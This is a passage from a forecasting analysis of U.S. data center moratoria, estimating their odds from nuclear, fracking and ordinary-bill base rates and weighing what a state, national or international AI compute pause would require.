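| State-year (one state observed for one year) | Whether any given state enacts one this year | 0 in 50 states in 2026 | 0.5/51 = 1% |

The count of 24 bills is a minimum. The Rockefeller Institute of Government lists 18 bill numbers, and other sources add at least six, including the pair that New York's legislature passed. Counting bills understates how often moratoria succeed, because the two chambers often file copies of the same proposal and only one copy can become law. Counting states avoids this problem.

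The number of states with moratorium bills grew quickly. The National Conference of State Legislatures knew of six in February 2026, according to *VT Data Center Overview* (McWard, 2026). In March, MultiState counted 14 bills in 11 states. By July, the North Dakota Legislative Council reports, the conference's count for the 2025–26 sessions had reached 15, which matches the Rockefeller Institute's 14 states plus Delaware. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) still gave "at least 15" in August. When no moratorium has passed, the estimate depends only on the number of states, so it would have been 7 percent in February and is 3 percent now.

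The list of 15 is also debatable. MultiState tracked a three-month pause in Illinois that neither list includes. Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria* (2026) describes a Kansas bill limited to counties short of water and a Missouri bill to keep hyperscale data centers off land zoned for farms, homes or conservation. Including all three would make 18 states and lower the estimate to 2.6 percent, a much smaller change than one success would make.

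### Data centers

The table counts successes up to December 5, 2026.

| Outcome | Successes | Out of | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A moratorium statute | 0 | 15 states with bills | 3.1% | 0–15% |
| A statewide pause by any route | 1 (New York) | 15 states with bills | 9.4% | 1–27% |
| A bill that passed both chambers | 2 (Maine, New York) | 15 states with bills | 15.6% | 3–36% |
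| A governor's order pausing permits | 2 (New York, Texas) | 50 states | 4.9% | 1–12% |

The 15 states in the second row don't include Texas because its legislature did not meet in 2026 and so had no bill. Adding Texas only because its governor acted would mean choosing a case by its outcome. Any governor could have tried an order, so the fair denominator for orders is all 50 governors. The count of two is uncertain because some of the orders other governors signed may also have paused permits.

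Sources report the status of the bills in ten of the 15 states. Bills failed in Georgia, Maryland, Minnesota, New Hampshire, Oklahoma, South Dakota, Virginia and Wisconsin. Maine's bill failed after a veto, and New York's is still pending. No source reports that a bill passed in Delaware, Michigan, Pennsylvania, South Carolina or Vermont, so the estimate counts the bills in those five states as failures.

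The 3.1 percent figure also counts New York as a failure, which is probably too pessimistic. Among well-documented bills that reached a governor and proposed a moratorium or ban on any kind of facility, 11 became law (including New Jersey's fracking bill, which the governor weakened) and governors vetoed two. That gives 11.5/14, or 82 percent. Vetoes are public and newsworthy, so this count should miss fewer failures than a count of bills that died in committee.

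Counting New York as four-fifths of a success gives (0.8 + 0.5)/16, or about 8 percent. Multiplying the 15.6 percent chance that a legislature passes a bill by the 82 percent chance that the governor accepts it gives 13 percent. The higher figure assumes that future governors will be more willing to accept a moratorium than Maine's was, so 8 percent seems the better starting point.

Governor Hochul may be less likely to sign than the 82 percent suggests, because her own order already gives her a pause. The delay is weak evidence either way, since the legislature passed more than 750 bills (Hughes 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*) and she held the cryptocurrency bill for nearly six months before signing it. The bill can also die without a veto if the legislature delivers it after adjourning and she doesn't sign it within 30 days (Mintz 2026). If she had only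 an even chance of signing, the estimate would fall from 8 to 6 percent. Once she decides, it will be 9 percent if she signs and 3 percent if she doesn't.

### Nuclear plants

Nuclear restrictions are old enough to give a rate per year. The calculation uses all 16 states that adopted one, from New Jersey in 1973 to West Virginia in 1996:

1. The period covers 24 years, so the 34 states that never adopted a restriction contribute 34 × 24 = 816 state-years.
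2. Each adopter contributes the years up to and including its adoption, since a state that already has a restriction can't adopt its first one. New Jersey contributes one year and West Virginia 24. The 16 adopters contribute 150 state-years together.
3. Sixteen adoptions in 966 state-years is 1.66 percent a year.
4. The chance that a state adopts within ten years is 1 − (1 − 0.0166)^10, or about 15 percent.

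The last step assumes that the chance was the same every year and in every state, and it was not.

| Change to the calculation | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|
| Count 14 adopters, leaving out Connecticut and New York | 13% |
| Use only 1973 to 1984 | 20% |
| Use only 1985 to 1996 | 9% |
| Continue the count to 2026 | 8% |

The end date affects the rate more than the choice of states does. Stopping at the last adoption raises the rate because it leaves out 30 years in which no other state adopted a moratorium, though few utilities wanted reactors for most of that time. The years from 1973 to 1984 are probably the closest match for a new and growing industry, which would favor a figure nearer 20 percent.

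Ballot measures allow a cleaner count because states publish the result whether a measure wins or loses. Voters approved four of the 21 statewide measures to restrict or close nuclear plants. Adding half a win and half a loss to that count gives 4.5/22, or a 20 percent chance that a measure wins once it reaches the ballot. The chance for a newly filed petition is lower, because some petitions don't get enough signatures to reach the ballot.

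### Fracking and the missing failures

Seven states paused or banned fracking between 2008 and 2019. The same method gives 516 state-years (43 × 12) for the other states and 48 for the seven adopters. Seven adoptions in 564 state-years is a rate of 1.24 percent a year, or 12 percent over ten years. Leaving out North Carolina, which paused permits as part of legalizing fracking, lowers the ten-year figure to 10 percent. Extending the count to 2026 and adding California's ban by regulation gives 9 percent.

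The data center figures suggest a rate similar to fracking's. About 30 percent of states had a moratorium bill in the 2025–26 sessions, and each had roughly an 8 percent chance of enacting it, so a state picked at random had about a 2.4 percent chance of enacting a moratorium. Over five two-year sessions, that comes to 11 percent. The close agreement is partly luck, but it is some reassurance that 8 percent is not wildly wrong.

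A fracking estimate based on proposals instead of state-years would be much less reliable. Accounts of the fracking debates describe statewide proposals to stop it in only nine states during those years: the seven adopters, plus California and Florida. Those counts give an estimate of 7.5/10, or 75 percent, but they almost certainly leave out many states where a bill died in committee without press coverage. Including ten such states would lower the estimate to 38 percent, and including 20 would lower it to 25 percent.

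Nuclear bills are even harder to count. No published tally covers the ones that failed in the 1970s and 1980s, and most legislatures' searchable online records begin later. An estimate of the chance of adoption per state-year doesn't require a count of failed bills, only the number of adoptions and the number of states. But a forecaster can't use it to work out how much the chance rises once somebody introduces a bill.

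Famous cases have the same bias, so the true success rate could be much lower than the even split among the 32 measures compared earlier. Suppose the true success rate is p, and all successes but only a share f of failures are recorded. The recorded success rate is then p/(p + (1 − p)f). If one proposal in ten succeeds and one failure in nine is recorded, the recorded success rate is 50 percent.

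### Copying and repeated attempts

Copying between states makes the nuclear estimate less certain, though it doesn't necessarily make the average rate wrong. If every independent decision to restrict reactors led one other state to follow, the 16 adoptions would provide only about as much information as eight independent ones. The 95 percent range for the ten-year chance would then widen from 9–24 percent to 7–28 percent.

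Because states copy each other, they also adopt moratoria unevenly over time. A quiet period can end suddenly once one state's moratorium passes and survives in court. A first data center statute would therefore probably raise the chances in other states, but one executive order and one vetoed bill are too little evidence to estimate by how much.

The success rate also depends on how repeated attempts are counted. Wisconsin's mining law and New York's cryptocurrency pause each passed on the second attempt, and Maryland's fracking pause passed on the third. That is three successes in seven if each legislative session with an attempt is counted separately, but three in three if each campaign is counted once. Persistence does not guarantee passage, however. Supporters in Virginia tried to stop fossil fuel projects in four different years and never succeeded.

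Counting by session is right for estimating whether this year's bill will pass, but counting by campaign is better for estimating whether a state will ever act. A state with an 8 percent chance of passing a moratorium in each of five sessions over a decade would have a 34 percent chance (1 − 0.92^5) of passing one in that time. That figure is probably too high for most states, because a legislature that rejects a moratorium once often has lasting reasons to reject it again, such as a large industry.

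### How ordinary bills compare

A forecaster could instead start from the share of all state bills that become law, but published figures for that share vary widely.

| Source | Period | Share of bills that became law |
|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 2025–26 sessions | About 9% |
| Quorum's *2025 State Legislative Trends Report* (2025) | January to June 2025 | 12% (15,951 of 130,120) |
| LexisNexis' *Why Some State Legislatures Pass More Bills Than Others* (2020) | A typical two-year period | About 20% |
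| FiscalNote (2024) | 2024 sessions | 26% |

The two highest figures are probably averages of the states' own rates, which count a state with a few hundred bills as much as one with many thousands. MultiState and Quorum pool all the bills, so states that introduce many bills and enact few pull the figure down. Rates vary widely between states. In 2024 Colorado enacted 74 percent of its bills and New Jersey 0.5 percent. By August 2026 Arkansas had enacted 176 of 182 bills, according to FiscalNote (2026), but its sessions in even-numbered years deal mainly with the budget.

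A state's high enactment rate is a poor predictor of whether a contested bill will pass there. Colorado enacted 70 percent of its bills in 2026, but both of its competing data center bills failed. Washington State enacted 422 of 1,905 bills in 2025, or 22 percent, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Statistical Summary 2025* (2025). The next year, its Senate let a bill fail that would only have regulated data centers.

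A bill's chances can also depend on who introduces it. In Kansas, 129 of the 707 bills introduced in 2025 became law, but individual legislators had introduced only three of the 129, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Summary of Legislation 2025* (2025). Committees introduced the rest. Kansas is an extreme case, since most states rely less on committees to introduce bills. Still, a moratorium introduced by an individual legislator may have worse odds than the statewide average.

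Other data center bills are a closer comparison. Bernard counted 473 of them in the 2026 legislative sessions, and 47 had become law or been adopted as resolutions by the end of July. If the 473 include the 43 bills he found in Congress, none of which passed, the state rate was 47 of 430, or 11 percent. McGuireWoods reports more than 40 laws from over 200 bills in 2025, and MultiState counted 267 bills that year, so the 2025 rate was roughly 15 to 20 percent.

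Moratoria have done worse so far than other data center bills, but the evidence for a real difference is thin. If each of the 15 states had an 11 percent chance of enacting its moratorium, there would still be an 18 percent chance that none did. Moratoria are probably still harder to pass, because many of the other data center laws order studies, require disclosure or address electricity rates, which threatens developers much less than a halt to construction.

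Congress enacts a smaller share of its bills than the states do. In 2025 it received just over 10,000 bills and enacted 2.3 percent of them, according to FiscalNote's *State Sessions 2025* (2025). State base rates would therefore overstate a federal bill's chance of becoming law.

Many local governments have restricted data centers, but the share of local proposals that pass is unknown because nobody has counted the towns that considered a pause and decided against it. A Bipartisan Policy Center report found 54 local data center moratoria by late July 2026, according to S&P Global, while McGuireWoods counted more than 100 local governments with bans or restrictions.

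### What prediction markets add

Prediction markets let people bet on an event, so the price of a "yes" share works as a rough probability. CoinRithm's *Will any state enact a data center moratorium in 2026?* (2026) shows "yes" at 54 percent on the exchange Kalshi. The market had $30 of liquidity and ten cents of trading in the previous day, so one small bet could have moved the price.

That price is undated, but the page shows about six months left before the January 1 deadline, so the price probably predates Hochul's July order. An executive order counts under the rules once the governor has signed and published it and it has legal effect, so hers probably qualifies even if no state enacts a statute. The same page lists a narrower market on another site, Manifold, on whether Hochul would sign the legislature's bill in 2026. It stands at 50 percent with no money traded, so that is most likely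 just the opening price.

Struct's larger market, *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?*, shows 260 traders and $38,162 in bets, but it covers a moratorium passed into law "anywhere in the United States", so a county ordinance might be enough. Neither this market nor Kalshi's can be used to forecast how many state legislatures will enact a moratorium.

The base rates give a rough forecast. If 15 states consider data center moratoria in the 2027–28 sessions and each has an 8 percent chance of passing one, the expected number of new statutes is 1.2, and the chance of at least one is about 71 percent. Using 3 percent for each state lowers that chance to 38 percent, and using 13 percent raises it to 87 percent. These calculations treat the states as independent, but states copy one another and share a national mood, so passing no statutes and passing several are both more likely than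 the calculations imply.

The November elections may have raised the chances of adoption in some states, and governors who prefer regulation to a moratorium may lower them in others. Neither effect has been measured, so they justify adjusting the base rate by only a few percentage points.

### The estimates together

The ranges are 95 percent intervals, except in the second and last rows, where they come from changing the method or the source. The nuclear range allows for copying.

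| What the estimate predicts | Estimate | Range | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state with a data center moratorium bill enacts it that session | 8% | 0–25% | Hochul will probably sign New York's bill |
| At least one state enacts a data center moratorium in 2027–28 | 71% | 38–87% | Fifteen states consider one and decide independently |
| A legislature with a data center moratorium bill passes it | 16% | 3–36% | The list of 15 states is nearly complete |
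| A governor accepts a moratorium bill that the legislature has passed | 82% | 59–97% | Few vetoes have gone unrecorded |
| A governor pauses data center permits by order in a given year | 5% | 1–12% | Only New York's and Texas's orders paused permits statewide |
| A given state restricts new nuclear plants within ten years | 15% | 7–28% | The count stops at the last adoption, in 1996 |
| A given state pauses or bans fracking within ten years | 12% | 5–23% | All 50 states belong in the denominator |
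| Voters approve a statewide nuclear restriction on the ballot | 20% | 7–39% | Measures to close working plants count alongside milder ones |
| An ordinary state bill becomes law | 12% | 9–26% | Every bill counts equally, whichever state it comes from |

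## What do these precedents imply for a pause on AI compute?

The state record is a fair guide to whether more states will halt new data centers. It is weak evidence about whether Congress will, and almost no help in forecasting a limit on training AI models or an international agreement. At least one state will probably enact a data center moratorium by the end of 2028 (about 70 percent). A national moratorium has perhaps a 1 percent chance of becoming law by then.

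### Four policies called a pause

People who call for an AI pause can mean very different things, and someone who supports one kind may oppose another.

| Kind of pause | What would stop | Who must agree | Fit with the state record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statewide halt | New data centers in one state | A legislature and governor, or a governor alone | Good |
| National halt | New data centers anywhere in the country | Congress and the president | Partial: the same buildings and complaints, but a different lawmaking process and much higher stakes |
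| Domestic training limit | Training of the most capable models, including in existing data centers | Congress and the president, or the companies themselves | Poor |
| International agreement | Training or construction in every country that joins | At least the United States and China | Almost none |

A limit on AI training would differ from nearly all the successful moratoria, which stopped new buildings. It would restrict what companies do with data centers they have already paid for. In that respect it resembles the attempts to close working nuclear plants, which voters rejected every time one reached a statewide ballot. A training limit would be somewhat less severe than a closure, since a data center that could not train new models could still run existing ones.

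The heads of AI companies have mostly endorsed a pause on the condition that others join. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing. They also cite Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who favored trying to slow down if other countries did. Neither was endorsing a halt in just one state or country.

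### The federal moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the Senate bill on March 25, 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a House version on June 24. The Senate text covers a data center that meets either of these tests:

- companies use it to develop or run AI models at scale, whatever its size;
- it can draw more than 20 megawatts, and it either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid.

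The bill would ban building or upgrading such data centers from the day it became law. Working data centers could keep running, but construction on half-built ones would have to stop. California's 1976 nuclear law, by contrast, exempted reactors that were substantially built, and voters rejected every statewide nuclear measure that put a half-built plant at risk. The bill also has no exemption for the military, hospitals, universities or projects that already have permits.

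To lift the moratorium, Congress would have to pass one or more laws ensuring that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before companies release them;
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, with policies to prevent job losses;
- new data centers do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and do create union jobs;
- affected communities can approve or reject each data center.

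One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly.

Congress can repeal any law it has passed, so a later majority could end the moratorium without meeting any of these conditions. But repeal would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and 41 senators could normally block it with a filibuster. In practice the bill would work like Rhode Island's nuclear law, under which construction has waited 52 years for a vote of the legislature.

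The bill would also ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers or large-scale AI training to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country would qualify at first, since even the United States would not have passed such laws yet. The export ban has no end date, so it would continue after construction resumed in the United States.

The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each data center's finances, water, energy, emissions, noise and wages. It could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The text sets no fine for a company that builds anyway.

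*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, describes the bill's purpose as slowing AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up". The Senate version would have the government check that AI products do not threaten "the future of humanity". *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's House office, uses "long-term economic and social stability" instead of that phrase in its summary, although Ocasio-Cortez still spoke of existential harm when introducing the bill.

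### Where the bill stands after the elections

The Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber when Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced it (PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). No committee is known to have voted on it since. Both versions will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so supporters will have to introduce them again.

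They will do so in a friendlier Congress, since Democrats won both chambers in November. On November 17, several House Democrats held a press conference to demand a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). They included Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which sets the terms on which most bills reach the House floor. Chellie Pingree of Maine and two newly elected members also took part. But the House bill had only nine cosponsors, all Democrats, when Ocasio-Cortez introduced it.

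Frank Pallone of New Jersey matters more than most of the sponsors because he is in line to chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee. He endorsed a national moratorium in June. A month later he said he would first seek federal rules on pollution, siting and electricity costs, and keep a moratorium in reserve (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*). In California in 1976, the threat of a drastic ballot initiative probably helped a milder moratorium pass, and Pallone would similarly use the threat of a moratorium to pass these milder federal rules.

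The party's leaders had not endorsed a moratorium by July. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said he had not articulated that position. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, told union leaders that the caucus had "not said, 'Don't build data centers.'" Siegel also quotes Kathy Castor, a senior Democrat on Pallone's committee, who opposed stopping everything at once. The election may have changed some minds, and Sanders has since said that Democrats have no more excuses.

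Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has also called for a halt, putting a data center moratorium on a list of priorities for the last weeks of the Republican majority. His spokesperson said it should last until Congress guarantees that electricity rates won't rise, according to a Washington Examiner report reposted in VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) names Roger Marshall of Kansas as a possible Republican ally, but he had promised to support only local moratoria. *Daily on Energy* (Patteson and Merino, 2026) reported on November 18 that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, remained firmly opposed.

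Congress has not passed a much weaker bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have made states consider charging data centers the full cost of the electricity infrastructure they need. The House passed it overwhelmingly, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026), and President Trump said he would sign it. CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* reports that a Senate Democrat blocked it in September for not going far enough.

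The objection to that bill was that it did too little, so its failure does not show that Congress is unwilling to restrict data centers. Democrats have several stronger proposals that stop short of a moratorium. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) describes one that would make data centers of 150 megawatts or more pay the grid costs they cause. Another, which Hawley sponsors with a Democrat, would keep new data centers of 20 megawatts or more off the grid, forcing them to supply their own power. This might work much like a moratorium for a developer that can't get a gas turbine.

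### Do data center moratoria make AI safer?

Many critics of the Sanders bill share its concern about AI. Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the nonprofit Public Knowledge, argues in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that the bill tries to slow AI indirectly, by regulating buildings to limit computing. This approach could fail at several steps.

**Existing computing.** Critics point out that AI companies would keep the data centers they have. They could spend their money on better algorithms and on securing power for later, so a year without construction might delay AI by only a few months. This is a good objection to most state moratoria, but it is less convincing against the Senate bill, which also bars upgrades. The bill counts server racks as part of the data center, so replacing old racks with faster ones would probably be illegal. Companies could keep running their current computers,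 but with each new generation of chips, these would fall further behind what the companies could otherwise have built.

Some critics also worry that AI capabilities would jump suddenly when the pause ends, because companies could then use years of better algorithms on new hardware. No construction boom followed the fracking pauses in New Jersey and North Carolina, but companies had little interest in drilling there, so those cases are weak evidence against such a jump.

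Purser's main example of leakage is Singapore, which paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022. Microsoft, Google and Amazon committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The small country's pause did not stop construction in its region, but these commitments don't show how much of that construction the pause caused. It is similarly hard to tell how many of the gas wells drilled in Pennsylvania during New York's fracking freeze were a result of the freeze.

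Leakage is a serious problem for a state moratorium, because a company that can't build in New York can build in Ohio and serve the same customers. A national halt would be harder to escape. Purser cites a projection that data center capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 to 3.3 gigawatts in five years. That increase is about a fifth of the capacity Virginia had in operation at the end of 2025. Foreign construction would surely speed up if the United States stopped, but other countries could not quickly replace what American companies plan to build.

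The sponsors intend the export ban to prevent leakage. It could work for a while, because American companies control much of the supply of advanced chips. Purser replies that long-lasting controls push countries such as China to develop their own chips, and that the bill would use American influence to promote labor and environmental rules that have little to do with AI safety. The bill does make an ally's access to chips depend on rules about jobs and electricity bills as well as safety. A ban limited to safety conditions would be easier for other governments to accept.

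AI made up only about a quarter of data center work in 2025, according to Purser, and the 20-megawatt test as written would also catch some sites that handle banking, shopping or video. Virginia's failed bill had a similar weakness, since its low threshold gave companies outside AI a reason to oppose it.

Purser warns that a moratorium led by progressives could turn AI safety into a left-wing cause just when it needs support from both parties. Poll results are mixed.

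| Poll | Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPB (2026), Oregon voters | Support a temporary block on building AI data centers | 77% | 51% |
| Change Research (2026), April | Support data center construction nationally | 23–24% | 47–52% |
| Change Research, April | Oppose construction locally | 73–76% | 53–55% |

Republicans are less hostile to data centers than Democrats, but about half would rather not have one nearby, and the Oregon result suggests that many would accept a pause. The idea has also become more popular, or at least better known. In March, Becker and Sagatelova found little support outside Washington for a national moratorium (*Do Americans Believe Banning Data Centers Will Lower Electricity Prices?*, a 2026 memo for the centrist think tank Third Way). By June, 49 percent of respondents supported a moratorium and 16 percent opposed one (Axios, *Data centers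 become the face of AI backlash*, 2026). A Heatmap poll found majority support for a nationwide halt. The questions differed, so we can't tell how much opinion moved.

The larger danger for AI safety may be that the coalition grows by leaving safety out. Congress could satisfy both Hawley and Pallone without passing any law about AI models. Hawley would end a moratorium once Congress guaranteed electricity rates. Pallone wanted one until data centers no longer harmed "our nation's air, water, and power bills", a phrase that Food & Water Watch's *Representative Pallone* quotes with approval.

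Supporters can reply that coalitions start this way. A reader who answered Purser's essay argued that the bill introduces people who worry about jobs or the environment to the risks of AI, while taking their own concerns seriously. That is plausible, but there is little sign of it in the states, whose bills contain almost no hostility to AI. OPB's poll is another reason to doubt that AI safety depends on this coalition, since 89 percent of Oregon voters wanted safety tests and state monitoring for the most powerful AI models, compared with 66 percent who wanted a construction pause.

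A pause helps safety only if someone uses the time. The Senate bill would make federal approval of AI products a condition for building again, which gives the industry a reason to accept such a law. But the bill would not fund safety research, and the reports it requires cover data centers, not models. Purser would rather have Congress fund an AI safety institute with the power to test advanced models. The state record gives little reason to expect answers by a deadline, since studies in both New York and North Carolina ran late.

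Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* adds a criticism from the left, arguing that moratoria would probably increase the concentration of wealth that their supporters want to reduce. North Carolina's pause on hog farms gives this argument some support, because it made existing permits more valuable. A halt on data centers could similarly protect Google, Amazon and Microsoft from new competitors, although the ban on upgrades would hurt them too.

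On this evidence, the critics are right that a statewide halt would do little to slow AI. They underrate how much a national halt with export controls could slow it, at least for a few years. But Congress is least likely to pass a bill strong enough to have that effect.

### Which preconditions are in place?

The state cases suggest six conditions that make a moratorium easier to pass. None is necessary, and the last is an inference from the kinds of facilities that states were willing to give up.

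| Precondition | Statewide halt | National halt | Domestic training limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A concrete local harm | Present | Present | Absent |
| A legal hook, such as an existing permit that officials can withhold | Present | Absent | Absent |
| A small local industry | Present in many states | Absent | Absent |
| A broad coalition | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| A willing executive | Present in a few states | Absent | Absent |
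| Alternatives to the paused facility | Present | Unclear | Unclear |

**Local harm.** Residents can point to electricity bills, noise and water use, and many local governments have responded by restricting or banning data centers. Heatmap counted more than 530 such counties and municipalities by August 2026, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). But Axios found that only 8 percent of opponents knew of a data center near their home. People can evidently oppose a harm they have only heard about, which may help a statewide campaign. Training a model causes no local harm beyond that of the data center where it happens.

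New York's governor could act alone because developers needed state permits. No federal agency licenses data centers as such, so a national halt would need a new law. A limit on AI training would need a new law and a way to measure what companies are doing inside their data centers.

Most states have few data centers compared with Virginia or Texas, but Congress represents all the large data center markets at once, along with the companies' headquarters and investors.

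**Coalition.** Environmental groups, many local residents and politicians from both parties want restrictions. Construction unions are likely to oppose them, as they did in New York and in California's fracking debate. The Senate bill promises union jobs only after the pause, when members who build data centers may already have lost work. On limiting training, polls show public support for stricter rules, but nobody has tested whether voters would accept stopping it altogether.

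Governor Hochul has imposed a halt, and the incoming governors of Georgia and Texas campaigned for one. But President Trump, whose term lasts until January 2029, wants more data centers.

**Alternatives.** States that refused reactors could burn coal or gas, and New Yorkers could buy gas from Pennsylvania after their own state stopped fracking. People in a state with no new data centers can likewise use AI that runs elsewhere. If the whole country stopped building, users would have to share existing capacity or rely on foreign data centers. The loss could be minor or serious, depending on how fast demand grows.

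### Where the comparison breaks down

Computing is easier to relocate than anything else states have paused, because a company training an AI model can find land, power and a fast connection in many places. A statewide halt therefore burdens the state's residents less, which perhaps makes it easier to pass, but it also does less to slow AI.

National security hardly came up in the debates over hog farms, mines and gas wells, because state legislators didn't have to consider whether a moratorium would help a rival power. It would dominate a debate over a national halt on AI compute. The University of Virginia's opinion project already treats public opposition to data centers as a constraint on American leadership in AI. Military planners and companies would argue that China would keep building. The Senate bill's export ban would only partly address that concern, since it could slow China's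 purchases of American hardware but not its construction with Chinese chips.

The sums at stake in AI are also much larger. Pacific Gas and Electric had spent at least $10 million on planning when it challenged California's nuclear law. The University of Virginia estimates that public opposition has stalled or blocked more than $100 billion in data center projects. Saudi Arabia alone has set aside $40 billion for AI, according to Purser. The AI industry can therefore pay for more lobbying than the hog companies or utilities could. It can also offer more in exchange for permission to build, such as new power plants or payments to towns.

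AI changes much faster than reactors or hog barns did. A year's delay therefore matters more, whether it helps or harms, and a legal definition can go out of date sooner. The bill's test of 20 kilowatts per rack might soon cover most new data centers, whatever they are used for. If AI companies learned to train models across many small sites, the part of the definition based on use would matter more than the part based on size, and inspectors would find the use part harder to apply.

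Public opinion has also moved quickly. Heatmap found that opposition to nearby data centers rose from just over 40% of Americans one fall to more than 70% in its latest poll. The success rate in 2027 could therefore be higher than in the 2026 sessions. An AI disaster could raise it further, while a recession that made construction jobs more valuable could lower it.

### Rough probabilities for a halt on construction

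| Event | Estimate | Plausible range | Inputs that are judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one state enacts a data center moratorium by the end of 2028 | 70% | 38–87% | Fifteen states consider one each two-year session, and they decide independently |
| Virginia, Texas or Georgia halts new data centers for at least a year by the end of 2028 | 15% | 5–30% | How much a large industry lowers the odds and a sympathetic governor raises them |
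| Congress enacts a national halt before January 2029 | 1% | 0.1–4% | Nearly everything |

The first estimate comes from the state base rate. It excludes governors' orders, which would further raise the chance of at least one new statewide halt.

A moratorium in Virginia, Texas or Georgia would affect far more computing than one in Vermont. If each had the ordinary 8 percent chance of enacting one in a session, the chance of at least one would be 22 percent. Halving each state's chance, because large industries are harder to stop, lowers that to 12 percent. The estimate of 15 percent is slightly higher because the new governors in Texas and Georgia might also act by order. But Texas Governor Greg Abbott's pause lasted less than four months, so an order there could easily end within a year.

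For a national halt, the only base rate is that Congress enacted 2.3 percent of the bills it received in 2025. Many of those bills were minor, and few faced an industry this large, so the true chance is probably lower. Another way to estimate it is to multiply the chances of the three steps a bill must pass:

1. The House passes a halt: 20 percent. Two likely committee chairs support the idea, but one of them prefers regulation, and the party's leaders had not endorsed it.
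2. The Senate also passes it: 15 percent. It would normally need 60 votes, and only one Republican senator has called for a national halt.
3. The president signs it or Congress overrides a veto: 25 percent. This may look high, but a halt that had won 60 votes in the Senate would already have considerable Republican support.

The product is 0.75 percent, or about 1 percent. Using 10 percent for every step gives 0.1 percent, and using 35, 30 and 35 percent gives about 4 percent. Readers can substitute their own inputs, but only quite optimistic ones give a result above 5 percent.

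The estimate covers any national halt, including one like Hawley's that would end once electricity rates were protected. The Sanders bill as written has a smaller chance because it requires more and has no exemptions. A new president in January 2029 could change the last step completely, so these figures should not be extended past that date.

### Why the other two kinds have no base rate

No national government is known to have ordered companies to stop training their most capable AI models, and no group of countries has agreed to do so. The formula used for state bills, (k + 0.5)/(n + 1), gives 50 percent when there have been no attempts, but that is only its starting value and isn't based on any evidence about AI.

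Proposals do exist. For example, the 2023 open letter quoted in the Senate bill asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if they refused. But if that letter counts as a failed attempt, it is unclear which petitions, speeches and draft treaties should also count. These differ so much in seriousness that the choice of cases would determine the answer.

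Research on technological restraint covers more than state moratoria, but it doesn't solve this problem. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argued in a 2022 essay that people have often slowed technologies that seemed valuable, including nuclear power, fracking, human cloning and geoengineering. AI Impacts has since collected case studies of technologies that people held back from despite strong incentives. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI law and policy, made a similar case in his 2022 survey *Paths Untaken*, which searches the history of restraint for lessons about AI.

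This work is good evidence that restraint is possible, contrary to the claim that people always build whatever they can. But these writers looked for examples of restraint, so their lists can't show how often attempts succeed. It is also hard to tell whether a technology stalled because people restrained it. Nuclear power is on Grace's list, for example, but the state moratoria probably stopped very few reactors.

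The closest precedent for a training limit may be the 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, which scientists proposed and largely observed themselves until they had agreed on safety rules. A small research community could do this with little money at stake. AI companies would give up a lead over competitors, and each would want proof that the others had stopped.

Arms control is the usual comparison for an international agreement. Purser credits the success of nuclear nonproliferation partly to rare materials that governments can track. Data centers mostly need ordinary things such as land, electricity and cooling, although the most advanced chips come from few suppliers. A forecast will therefore depend on whether it compares AI with nuclear weapons or with biological weapons, which a country can develop secretly in ordinary laboratories. Which comparison fits better depends on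 whether inspectors could verify how much computing a country uses for AI, and on whether the United States and China would let them in.
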